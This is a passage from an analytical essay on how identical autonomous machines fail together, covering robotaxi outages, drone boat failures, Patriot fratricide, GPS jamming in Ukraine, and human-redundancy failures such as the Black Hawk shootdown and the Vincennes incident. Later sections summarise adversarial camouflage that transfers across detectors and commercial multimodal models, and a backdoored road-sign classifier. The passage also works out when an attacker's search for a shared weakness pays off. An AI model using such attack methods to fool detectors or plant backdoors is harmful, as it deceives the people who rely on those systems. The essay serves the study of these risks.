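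If the cars did lose a shared link, the trigger reached them all through the network, so their surroundings hardly mattered. The whole fleet did not necessarily stop. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan as of late 2024, and the reports do not establish how many were driving that night or why some might have kept their connection.

The stopping rule makes some sense for a single car that can no longer call for help, but when a hundred cars follow it together, they block the city's ring roads. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A draft Chinese safety standard completed in June 2026 requires automated cars to cope on their own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A lost connection would still affect every car at once, but each could respond to the road around it.

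Designers of armed drones face the same choice with higher stakes. They must decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact should land, fly home or continue its mission, and every copy within reach of a jammer will do the same thing. A drone that continues its mission may attack without supervision, while air-defence drones that all land may leave a city open to attack.

A group failure can also keep machines out of service long after the event. Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day, and cars returned to some suburbs only in August. In April, authorities across China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, including to Baidu's competitors, and resumed only after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). An army that discovers a serious fault in one drone may likewise have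 to ground every copy, including those that would never have encountered the conditions that trigger it.

The closest military parallel is a US Navy test in May 2025. Sailors were trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, the American company Anduril's control program, when boats rejected the sailors' inputs and automatically idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which reprints part of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes crews towing boats ashore until nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says more than a dozen boats idled. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration.

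The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril responded to this and other reports of failed tests in a blog post. It wrote, "We do fail … a lot," but called the reported failures a tiny fraction of thousands of tests and accused competitors of feeding journalists selected stories. Neither explained in its reply why so many boats idled together. The sailors' warning suggests a shared configuration error, though the published extracts do not show what it was or whether the boats stopped at the same moment. Nobody reported injuries or shots, but the idle boats were a hazard to other vessels and would have been easy targets in a battle.

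A test the following month shows why it matters how many machines a command reaches. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post reprinting a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a drone boat with software from another company, L3Harris. While another vessel was towing the boat, an operator on the dock accidentally sent it a message that unlocked its autonomous mode. The boat sped off, capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water. No other boat sped off, because the message went only to that one. If the operator had been able to send it to the whole group with one keystroke, the same mistake could have set off all of them.

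Patriot's second wrongful shootdown of 2003 did involve an order to several batteries. After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so crews left their batteries in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher could fire on its own. The first available launcher shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

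That order removed the same safeguard from every battery at once, but with a single false track, they had only one thing to shoot at. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Software updates

An update can give a whole fleet a new fault and trigger it in the same step, as when a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. If installation triggers the fault, machines fail in the order they install the update, and drones that are out of contact or in storage fail later or not at all. If something else triggers it, such as a date, spreading installation over several weeks will not stop the machines from failing together afterwards.

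An update can also synchronise an old fault. Many updates require a restart, and if the whole fleet restarts on the same night, all its clocks start together. A timing error like the one at Dhahran would then affect every battery at the same hour instead of on different days.

Machines need updates to fix existing faults, so refusing them is no solution. Before the Scud hit Dhahran, specialists had already identified Patriot's timing problem and written a correction. They gave it little priority because, according to *Machine Failing*, they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without a restart. The correction arrived the day after the attack. A commander has to weigh the known fault in the old software against a possible one in the new, and may be able to limit both risks by updating a few units first.

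### When every machine asks for help at once

Machines can overwhelm their human supervisors even when none of the machines malfunctions. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs 800 to 1,000 robotaxis. Some of them blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

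Waymo explained the mechanism in a company post a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, so most of them evidently got through. But the requests came in a sudden burst, staff fell behind, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

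A rough calculation shows why ordinary staffing fails when every machine needs help at once. Suppose a thousand machines each ask for help about once every hundred minutes, at random times, and an operator takes a minute on average to answer. About ten requests arrive each minute, enough to keep ten operators busy on average. With twenty operators, only about one request in 270 has to wait at all, according to Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues. But if the lights go out and all thousand machines ask at once, the operators can answer only about twenty a minute, so the last machine waits about fifty minutes.

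The burst would barely show in daily totals, because the operators normally answer 14,400 requests a day and another thousand adds only 7%. The variance formula used for failures also applies to requests. If requests are independent, the number open at any moment averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, so twenty operators can comfortably handle them. If the correlation between requests is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. Answering all thousand machines within a minute would take about one operator per machine, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

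San Francisco's emergency services ended up covering part of the shortage. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, complained that police officers and other responders were having to move the cars themselves. Waymo has since updated the software. If the update lets cars proceed with fewer confirmations, it will shorten the queue but leave more decisions to the shared software.

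For a fleet of armed drones, the equivalent of a power cut might be smoke, a new enemy decoy or a sudden mass attack. Any of these could make hundreds of drones uncertain at once and fill the operators' screens with requests to fire. If the drones hold fire until they get an answer, the defence may collapse when the commander most needs it. If they fire after a time limit without an answer, human control ends at that same moment. Operators may also try to keep up by approving faster, so that a human still approves each request but the approval loses much of its value.

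### Approvers who rely on one model

Even with plenty of staff, human approval breaks the correlation only if the approvers can tell when the model is wrong. Suppose a thousand drones all mistake friendly trucks for enemy ones, and each asks a different operator for permission to fire. If every operator examines the image and independently catches nine mistakes in ten, about 100 wrong shots go ahead. If the operators see only the label "enemy truck" and a confidence score, nearly all of the thousand shots may go ahead, however different the operators are.

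An army can't tell from ordinary performance figures whether its operators check a model's output or approve everything. When the model is right 99.9% of the time, an operator who approves everything is also right 99.9% of the time. To find out, the army would have to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the operators catch.

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to help identify suspected militants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *Lavender*, an April 2024 article for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the system about 90% accurate, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the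 underlying data. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

If the sample was representative, a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The errors Abraham reports also had a pattern. Lavender sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, as well as militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. A source said the developers had included civil defence workers among the militants in the training data. Checking that the target was a man would catch almost none of these errors, and a hundred officers applying that check would miss the same civil defence worker as readily as one would.

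The Israeli army disputes the account, denying that it used an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. The disagreement concerns both what officers were supposed to do and what they did, and the public evidence does not resolve it. In Abraham's account, Lavender only marked people as targets, and officers approved the strikes, including those that killed people who had been wrongly marked.

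Officers who judged each person from the original intelligence before seeing the system's rating could catch more of its mistakes, though they might still share an error in the intelligence. They would also need far longer than twenty seconds a person. At ten minutes each, a list of 37,000 names would take more than 6,000 hours, which a hundred officers could finish in about eight days of eight-hour shifts.

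## Enemies who search for a shared weakness

Most of the failures described so far were accidents. As Scharre points out, everyone who runs a nuclear plant or a spacecraft is trying to make it work safely, while a weapon always has an opponent. Accidents happen in more or less random situations, so a fault with a rare trigger may stay hidden for years if only an accident can expose it. An enemy looks for the trigger and repeats it once it works. An enemy who knows that the drone fleet in the earlier example fails in low sun on wet snow can wait for such an evening to attack. The fleet's low average failure rate is then a poor guide to how it will perform that night.

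Identical copies also make the search easier. A captured drone runs the same model as the drones still flying, so enemy engineers can test tricks on it in private. If a random scene has a one in a million chance of exposing a weakness, and their simulator runs a hundred scenes a second, they will find such a scene in under three hours on average. A prisoner is much less useful for this, because the next soldier may react differently.

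The developer can run the same search before releasing the model but has to find every weakness, while the enemy needs only one. If a model has ten weaknesses and the developer has an independent 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is about 35%.

### What a search is worth

An enemy pays for the search once and can then use the result against every copy. Let *C* be the cost of the search and *s* the chance that it succeeds. Let *N* be the number of copies the enemy can attack before someone fixes the fault, *v* the value to the enemy of disabling one copy, and *c* the cost of each attack. The search pays on average if

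*sN*(*v* − *c*) > *C*.

Suppose an enemy's search for a shared weakness costs $10 million and has an even chance of success, disabling a drone is worth $50,000, and each attack costs $10,000. The search breaks even at 500 drones. Against a thousand, it returns $20 million on average, twice its cost. If every drone had its own separate weakness, the enemy would need a new search for each one, and each search would return at most $20,000 on average.

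If the thousand drones are split equally among four designs, and a trick that works on one design never works on another, each search can disable only 250 drones and returns $5 million, so a rational enemy would not start. But if the trick also disables a fraction *t* of the drones of the other designs, one successful search disables 250 × (1 + 3*t*) drones, and searching is profitable again once *t* exceeds one third. Splitting also doesn't protect a large enough force. With 4,000 drones in four designs, each design is worth attacking separately.

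The defender can also spread its costs across the fleet. One team can write a correction and send it to every copy, so a $5 million fix costs $5,000 per drone in a fleet of a thousand. A larger fleet therefore justifies more spending by both sides, and much of the outcome depends on how many drones the enemy can disable before the fix arrives.

### Disabling weapons and redirecting them

Some attacks only stop a weapon from working, while others turn it against a target the enemy chooses, which is worth more to the enemy. If each redirected drone in the example also destroyed $200,000 of its own side's equipment, the search would break even at 84 drones instead of 500. But redirection usually takes more precise control, which raises the cost of the search.

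*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, hacking and supply-chain infiltration among the possible causes of failure. Jamming drowns out a signal and mainly disables a weapon, while spoofing replaces the signal with a false one and can redirect the weapon. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a bomb that loses its guidance still lands, possibly away from its target.

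An enemy can also exploit a machine's normal behaviour without breaking into it. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking. His example is the crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. American prosecutors later charged a London-based trader with using trading algorithms to manipulate the market, though researchers still dispute how much that trader contributed to the crash. The military equivalent would be to learn what conditions make a drone attack, retreat or land, and then create those conditions.

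An enemy who can tamper with training data can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University trained a road-sign classifier on pictures that included altered, mislabelled examples. It classified ordinary signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign. Standard accuracy tests would miss this fault because the test pictures do not contain the sticker. As with accidental labelling errors, buying different designs does not help if their developers all trained them on the same pictures.

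An attacker who takes over the channel for commands or updates may not need a flaw in the model. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers got into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat, and sent commands that knocked tens of thousands of modems across Europe offline. Western governments blamed Russia. Someone with the same access to armed drones might be able to give them new targets. An army can make its drones reject any command without a valid digital signature, but if one key signs everything, anyone who steals it can command the whole fleet.

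### Excalibur under Russian jamming

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly weapons can lose their value when they all depend on the same thing. Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that uses GPS to steer to coordinates entered by its crew. Every shell relies on the same satellite signal, though Excalibur isn't an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't choose its targets. In its report for the 2014 fiscal year, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, put the current version's reliability at 97%. That figure measures how often the shell worked in the tests, not how often it would hit its target under enemy jamming.

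Ukraine received the satellite-guided shells in March 2022, and a year later they suddenly began to miss, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*. The suspected cause was jamming, a fairly simple technique. In Business Insider's *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine* (2024), the electronic warfare expert Thomas Withington describes it as blasting the receiver with noise until it loses the satellite signal.

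In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of the damage. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10% did some months later. The exact rate is uncertain, according to the assessments, because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and nobody observed where many of them landed.

In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, written testimony to a US House committee, Patt (2024) gave a steeper fall, from 70% to 6% after six weeks. He credited the figures to Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at the British think tank RUSI. The six weeks may run from when Russia began jamming the shells in earnest, since six weeks from first use would not fit with a year of good results. The same jamming worked on any shell that flew through it, so the Russians did not have to defeat each shell separately.

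Ukrainian crews largely gave up on Excalibur in 2023, partly because each shot also needed time-consuming calculations and programming. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that the United States then stopped sending the shells.

Engineers had more success with the JDAM, a guidance kit for bombs dropped from aircraft. It reached Ukraine in February 2023, and within weeks jamming was making bombs miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. An improved version arrived in May. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer and hit rates fell to a low in July, but they were above 60% for much of the year. Jamming could also push HIMARS rockets 15 metres or more off target, so Ukrainian forces sometimes used drones to destroy known jammers before firing. Ukraine's command also asked for older unguided rockets, which don't use a signal that can be jammed.

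Jamming degraded Excalibur shells, JDAM bombs and HIMARS rockets, which are very different weapons, because all three use GPS. Ukrainian officials considered the British Storm Shadow missile less susceptible to jamming because it has two other ways to navigate, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. The small GBU-39 bomb hit its target nearly 90% of the time when aircraft dropped it, but a version launched from the ground did badly. The officials expected the weapons that still worked in 2024 to lose much of their effect within a year.

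### Images that fool several detectors

Drones that recognise targets by camera can operate without GPS, but an enemy may then attack the detector, the software that finds objects in images. Researchers make deceptive patterns by showing a detector a picture of a patterned object and gradually changing the pattern to lower the detector's confidence. A pattern "transfers" if it also works on detectors that weren't used to make it. Transfer rates indicate how much protection a mix of detector designs can give, though the share of pictures that fool a detector is only a rough guide to the share of drones an enemy could disable.

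Some experiments support using different designs. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) printed patterns on clothing to hide people from overhead cameras. A pattern made against one detector in the YOLO family fooled another 87% of the time. Patterns made against YOLO models fooled Faster R-CNN, which works differently, only 4 to 30% of the time, below the one-third threshold in the example above. But a pattern made against a transformer, a third kind of detector, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, so protection in one direction does not guarantee it in the other. The low figures for Faster R-CNN are also doubtful, because in a separate comparison in the same paper, a YOLO pattern fooled it 77 to 79% of the time.

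A bigger difference in method gave more protection. Huang and colleagues also tested the pattern against software that follows a person from frame to frame. ByteTrack, which relies on a detector, failed 89% of the time with the pattern and 8% without it. SiamRPN++, which uses no detector and instead matches each frame against a stored picture of the person, failed only 6% of the time with the pattern and 5% without it.

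In other tests, camouflage designed to fool one detector also fooled others. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, describes a way to digitally repaint vehicles so that they blend into their surroundings. The researchers designed the camouflage against Faster R-CNN, then tried it on other detectors with aerial photographs. Average precision, a score that reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms, fell from 95% to 19% for YOLOv8 and from 98% to 34% for ViTDet, a transformer. Most of these tests altered photographs, which is easier than painting a real vehicle, but projecting the patterns onto 3D-printed models also lowered a detector's confidence.

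An enemy who expects a mixed fleet can prepare for it by training one pattern against several designs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, chose four detectors that were as unlike one another as possible and optimised a single car camouflage against all four. The camouflage fooled detectors it had not been trained on about 80% of the time in simulation and 71 to 73% of the time on a physical 1:18 scale model car. Training on two very similar detectors was far less effective. Adding a fifth detector to the original four improved the results little, apparently because the four between them already had most of its weaknesses.

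With 70% transfer, one successful search in the earlier example would disable 775 of the thousand drones across all four designs. The expected return on a $10 million search would be $15.5 million, so using four designs would no longer deter the attack, though it would still save 225 drones. Training against four detectors may cost more than training against one, which would restore some of the deterrent.

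Results outside the laboratory could be weaker. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), patterns designed to defeat face recognition transferred to some extent between all the models tested, but transformers were more resistant, and in real settings the patterns often failed to prevent recognition. Altered traffic signs in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) fooled other networks up to 74% of the time but did poorly against one with a different architecture. Patches made against Faster R-CNN in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) cut confidence by an average of 52% across several detectors when the researchers both developed and applied them physically. On a potted plant, one patch cut Faster R-CNN's confidence by 42% and YOLOv11's by 100%.

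A pattern that makes a detector misjudge an object's position may be harder to transfer to other detectors than one that hides the object. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a painted pattern made a car appear up to 0.70 metres from its true position, enough to make a simulated self-driving car brake hard in many trials. On detectors other than the one it was made for, the shift was at most 0.13 metres.

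The results differ for large general-purpose models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested altered images on five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose internals are not public. Each image was meant to make the model see a particular other picture, and this worked 67% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the best earlier method. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from all three companies described the same altered panda as a dog. These attackers could change any pixel in the image, which someone painting a truck cannot do. Still, the results show that rival companies' models can make the same specific mistake, and that attackers are getting better at causing it.

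### Deceiving an army of people

A single trick can also fool many soldiers. Smoke, darkness and camouflage nets work on nearly everyone because human eyes are much alike. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. Those commanders decided where the soldiers went, so the Allies did not have to fool each soldier to keep strong German forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy.

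An enemy can therefore apply the same inequality to people, but the search is harder. Nobody can run a million trials of a ruse on an exact copy of the opposing army, and a failed attempt in the field may give the trick away. Soldiers who survive a ruse can also adapt and warn others. If one unit knows about a trick, and every unit that knows tells one new unit a day, more than a thousand will know after ten days. Copied drones don't adapt to one another's losses unless engineers have designed them to, but once a fix is ready, every connected drone can receive it within hours. The JDAM fix came about three months after the weapon arrived, which is much longer than word of mouth would have taken.

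The gap narrows when programmers are close to the fighting. Patt reports that Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones achieve about 50% effectiveness, while units that wait for a company to make changes struggle to reach 20%. He also reports that a new weapon has about two weeks of peak effectiveness before countermeasures appear, so a fix that takes months will usually come too late.

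Word of mouth spreads false alarms as readily as true ones. In December 1944 German commandos in American uniforms slipped behind American lines in the Ardennes. The news travelled fast, and sentries began questioning strangers about baseball and state capitals. The checks made it harder for the commandos to move around but also delayed genuine Americans. One sentry stopped General Omar Bradley and asked for the capital of Illinois. Bradley correctly said Springfield, but the sentry thought it was Chicago.

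## How independently soldiers err and how well they check one another

A whole army can fall for one ruse, but the case for human variety depends on whether soldiers usually make mistakes independently and whether they correct one another. Most of the evidence on both points comes from accident investigations.

### What makes soldiers differ and what makes them alike

Differences in position, experience, temperament and attention reduce the correlation between soldiers' failures, because they have little to do with what the next soldier is doing. A soldier on a roof may see that an approaching truck carries children, while one behind a wall sees only its front. A veteran may recognise the sound of friendly mortars when a recruit would fire back. Some people shoot sooner than others, and at any moment a few are tired or looking the other way.

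Other influences make many people react in the same way, and training is designed to do this. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, quotes the leader of an American Patriot platoon who thought the simulated air battles were too crowded to be realistic: "all it trains you to do is just react." Every crew that trained on those battles could have picked up the same habit. Doctrine defines what counts as a hostile act for an entire army, and one intelligence report can give every unit in a region the same wrong address. A commander who calls a village hostile changes how each soldier in the company sees the people there.

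Fear also spreads through a group that has lived through the same attacks. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both of the jet's crew survived. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024), written within days and before any investigation had reported, guessed that recent missile and drone attacks had led the ship's crew to expect any unidentified contact to be a threat.

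The correlation between two soldiers' errors therefore depends on how many of these influences they share. Gunners in one crew share nearly all of them, while gunners in different divisions may share only training and doctrine.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The operation, which protected Kurdish refugees, had run for three years without a major accident, and the weather was clear. Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, examined the disaster person by person and team by team in *Friendly Fire* (2000), mainly to explain why so many trained people failed to stop it.

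The fighters were to search the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered. The helicopters had permission to enter early, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, almost everyone involved had told the pilots that no friendly helicopters would be there.

When the lead pilot picked up a slow, low contact on radar, an electronic check should have identified it. The F-15 sent a signal requesting a code, but the helicopters were still using the code for flights over Turkey. Another type of query showed a friendly reply for about one second and then nothing. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, notes that this query should have worked whatever code the helicopters used, and that an Air Force analysis could not explain why it had not.

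The next safeguard was an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracked and directed the operation's flights. The crew knew the Black Hawks had entered the zone. The lead pilot reported the contact twice. A controller first replied that the AWACS had no radar contact there, then that it had one, but never mentioned friendly helicopters. By then mountains had blocked the helicopters' signals and their label had dropped off the crew's screens. One officer had put an arrow on a senior colleague's display to ask about the lost label, but the colleague did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

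The lead pilot then flew past the helicopters, compared them with silhouettes in a book and decided that they were Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. The Air Force had trained him on photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground, none of which showed the extra fuel tanks that these two Black Hawks were carrying. GAO thought it unlikely that either pilot could have seen the helicopters' markings at that speed and distance. Snook argues that the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters because his view was ambiguous, the briefings had led him to expect no friendly helicopters, and he wanted to take a rare peacetime chance to shoot down an enemy.

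The wingman should have caught the mistake. When the lead pilot asked him to confirm the identification, he answered "tally two", which the lead pilot took as agreement. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. He had not identified them, but he did not say so, and he shot one down on the lead pilot's instruction.

An officer aboard the AWACS also had the authority to stop the attack. The rules required the pilots to report unknown aircraft to him, but they did not. GAO found that a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off another intercept, and the director of operations had then repeated the reporting rule. On the day of the shootdown, the officer expected the pilots to ask for guidance. In testimony quoted in *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, he said he "did nothing" when he heard them identify two Hinds.

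It was the AWACS crew's first day working together, so the operation had put experienced instructors on board to watch them as a backup. Leveson and colleagues report that one instructor was taking a break in the galley while another had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

### Why the checks failed together

Armed forces count on one person catching another's mistake, which researchers call social redundancy. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010) applies the term to the two pilots of an Apache attack helicopter, who may face enemies that are hard to recognise. Snook calls it a fallacy to believe that such checks simply add up, and argues that when everyone is responsible, no one is. When investigators asked the AWACS crew's senior director who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, he replied, "No one is responsible."

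A shared false belief can make people much more likely to miss the same mistake. Suppose four people each miss a colleague's mistake one time in ten. If they miss independently, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. Now suppose that on one day in twenty they all hold the same false belief, such as that no friendly helicopters are nearby. Each then misses 80% of mistakes, compared with about 6% on other days. Each person still misses 10% on average, but all four now miss the same mistake about one time in fifty. The correlation between any two people's failures is about 0.29.

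The people involved in the Black Hawk case made different mistakes. Investigators found more than 130, including wrong codes, vague radio calls and lapses of attention. A false belief about who was in the area made the mistakes harder to notice, and several people relied on someone else to speak up. The failure took a combination of many small mistakes, whereas a single fault is enough to make copies of a machine fail together.

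Snook also blames "practical drift", the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. The AWACS crews had stopped handing helicopters over from the en route controller to the no-fly zone controller, probably because the helicopters usually stayed close to the border. Skipping the handover saved work, but one day two helicopters flew deep into the zone. Snook attributes the missing handover partly to a broken terminal that kept the two controllers apart, but Leveson and colleagues point out that controllers normally skipped it even when sitting side by side. If they are right, repairing the terminal would not have restored the check.

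Variety between units might have prevented the shootdown. The head of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' flight schedules, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. The F-15 squadron, which had no such need, did not have the schedules. The operation's commander flew with the F-16 squadron, saw the schedules in its briefings and assumed that every squadron had them. If F-16s had searched the zone that morning, their pilots might have known whose helicopters they had found.

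### How the Vincennes crew came to share a false reading

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Its crew remembered that missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark the year before. They also knew that Iran might have F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had taken off from.

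One operator's equipment showed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had probably left its range setting on the airport, so the equipment picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The report of a possible F-14 went out over the ship's internal voice network, and others began to treat the contact as a fighter. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged the remark, but the crew did not settle the question.

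As the aircraft came closer, crew members called out that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing steadily. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Others have proposed that the computer had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a different aircraft, so anyone asking about the old number would have got that aircraft's altitude instead. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

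Although the crew had several people reading several displays, their readings were no longer separate judgements once they had all heard "F-14". If eleven people who each identify an aircraft correctly 80% of the time judge independently and take a vote, the majority will be wrong about 1.2% of the time. If ten of them adopt the judgement of whoever speaks first, the group will be wrong 20% of the time. The voice network helped people share information, but it also let one false reading influence all the others.

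David Carlson, commander of the frigate Sides, was also tracking the aircraft but did not consider it a threat. He later recalled thinking that the Vincennes's crew, with their more advanced radar, must know something he did not. The two captains' errors were therefore not fully correlated, but Carlson's better judgement did not reach Rogers in time to help.

### Stanislav Petrov's judgement

Humans can also resist a false signal. On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and knew the system was new and not fully reliable. Ground radar later detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered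 sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov did not control any missiles, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. But his superiors would have had only minutes to question it. He later said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, while he had a civilian education, and that they might have reported an attack.

If he was right about them, the outcome depended on the duty roster. If half of the centre's officers would have believed the system, the chance of a false report that night was 50%, however much the officers differed, because only one of them was on duty. Human variety protects against a single bad signal only when several people judge it separately and at least one can stop the response. With one person on duty, variety matters over many nights, since different officers would be unlikely to make the same mistake every time,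 while a faulty machine could repeat it whenever the clouds and sunlight lined up.

Petrov's story is also famous because he was right. An officer who wrongly dismissed a real warning would have shown the same independence. The case shows that a trained officer can reject what a machine reports, but not how often officers would.

### Why extra guards can reduce security

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire, for three reasons that also apply to soldiers checking one another.

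An added component can cause the whole system to fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells Sagan's example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping during a flight and a one in 10 million chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. The chance of a crash is about 1.2 in a million with two engines and 0.3 in a million with three, but it rises to 0.4 in a million with four. Beyond three engines, the added risk of an explosion outweighs the benefit of another spare.

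Each added guard raises the chance that a force includes a traitor. Two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, a case covered in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. If each guard has an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, a force of five has a 5% chance of including at least one traitor, and a force of twenty has an 18% chance. But one traitor may do less damage in a larger force. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) points out that a traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, while twenty guards with one traitor could probably still win. A larger force can also make sure that nobody works alone in a critical place.

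People may also do less when they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students sitting alone heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% among those who believed there was one other listener, and to 31% among those who believed there were four. If real groups had behaved this way and each person had acted independently, adding listeners would have barely changed the chance that at least one would seek help, which would have been 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five.

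Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that something similar happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year because its designers had put switches in upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman thinks having so many reviewers made each one less careful, but they may also have trusted the same faulty drawings. Naming one responsible reviewer would reduce shirking but would not correct the drawings.

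People may also take more risks because they trust the backup. Norman describes workers who go past the first limit on a machine because a second limit will stop it. The Patriot crews who relied on standby launchers in 2003 may have faced a similar temptation. Norman's fourth problem is that dedicated workers get around safety rules that slow them down. The AWACS controllers who stopped handing over helicopters fit this description.

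### How strong these effects are

Sagan's shirking model starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn objects that this assumption determines the result, and tries other models in which each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed factor. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

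| Number of guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies by 0.85 | Each multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

In Sagan's version, a third guard makes the site slightly less secure, and six guards are useless. Bunn finds this implausible, because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. With the mildest form of shirking, adding guards is almost always worthwhile. He also suggests that larger numbers may make guards more effective. Some American guards said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a stronger force might fight.

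Bunn knew of no public data on how strong these effects were, so choosing a curve could not settle the argument. The calculations also assume that, given each guard's effectiveness, the guards succeed or fail independently. If the guards all rely on the same broken alarm, even the most favourable column is too optimistic.

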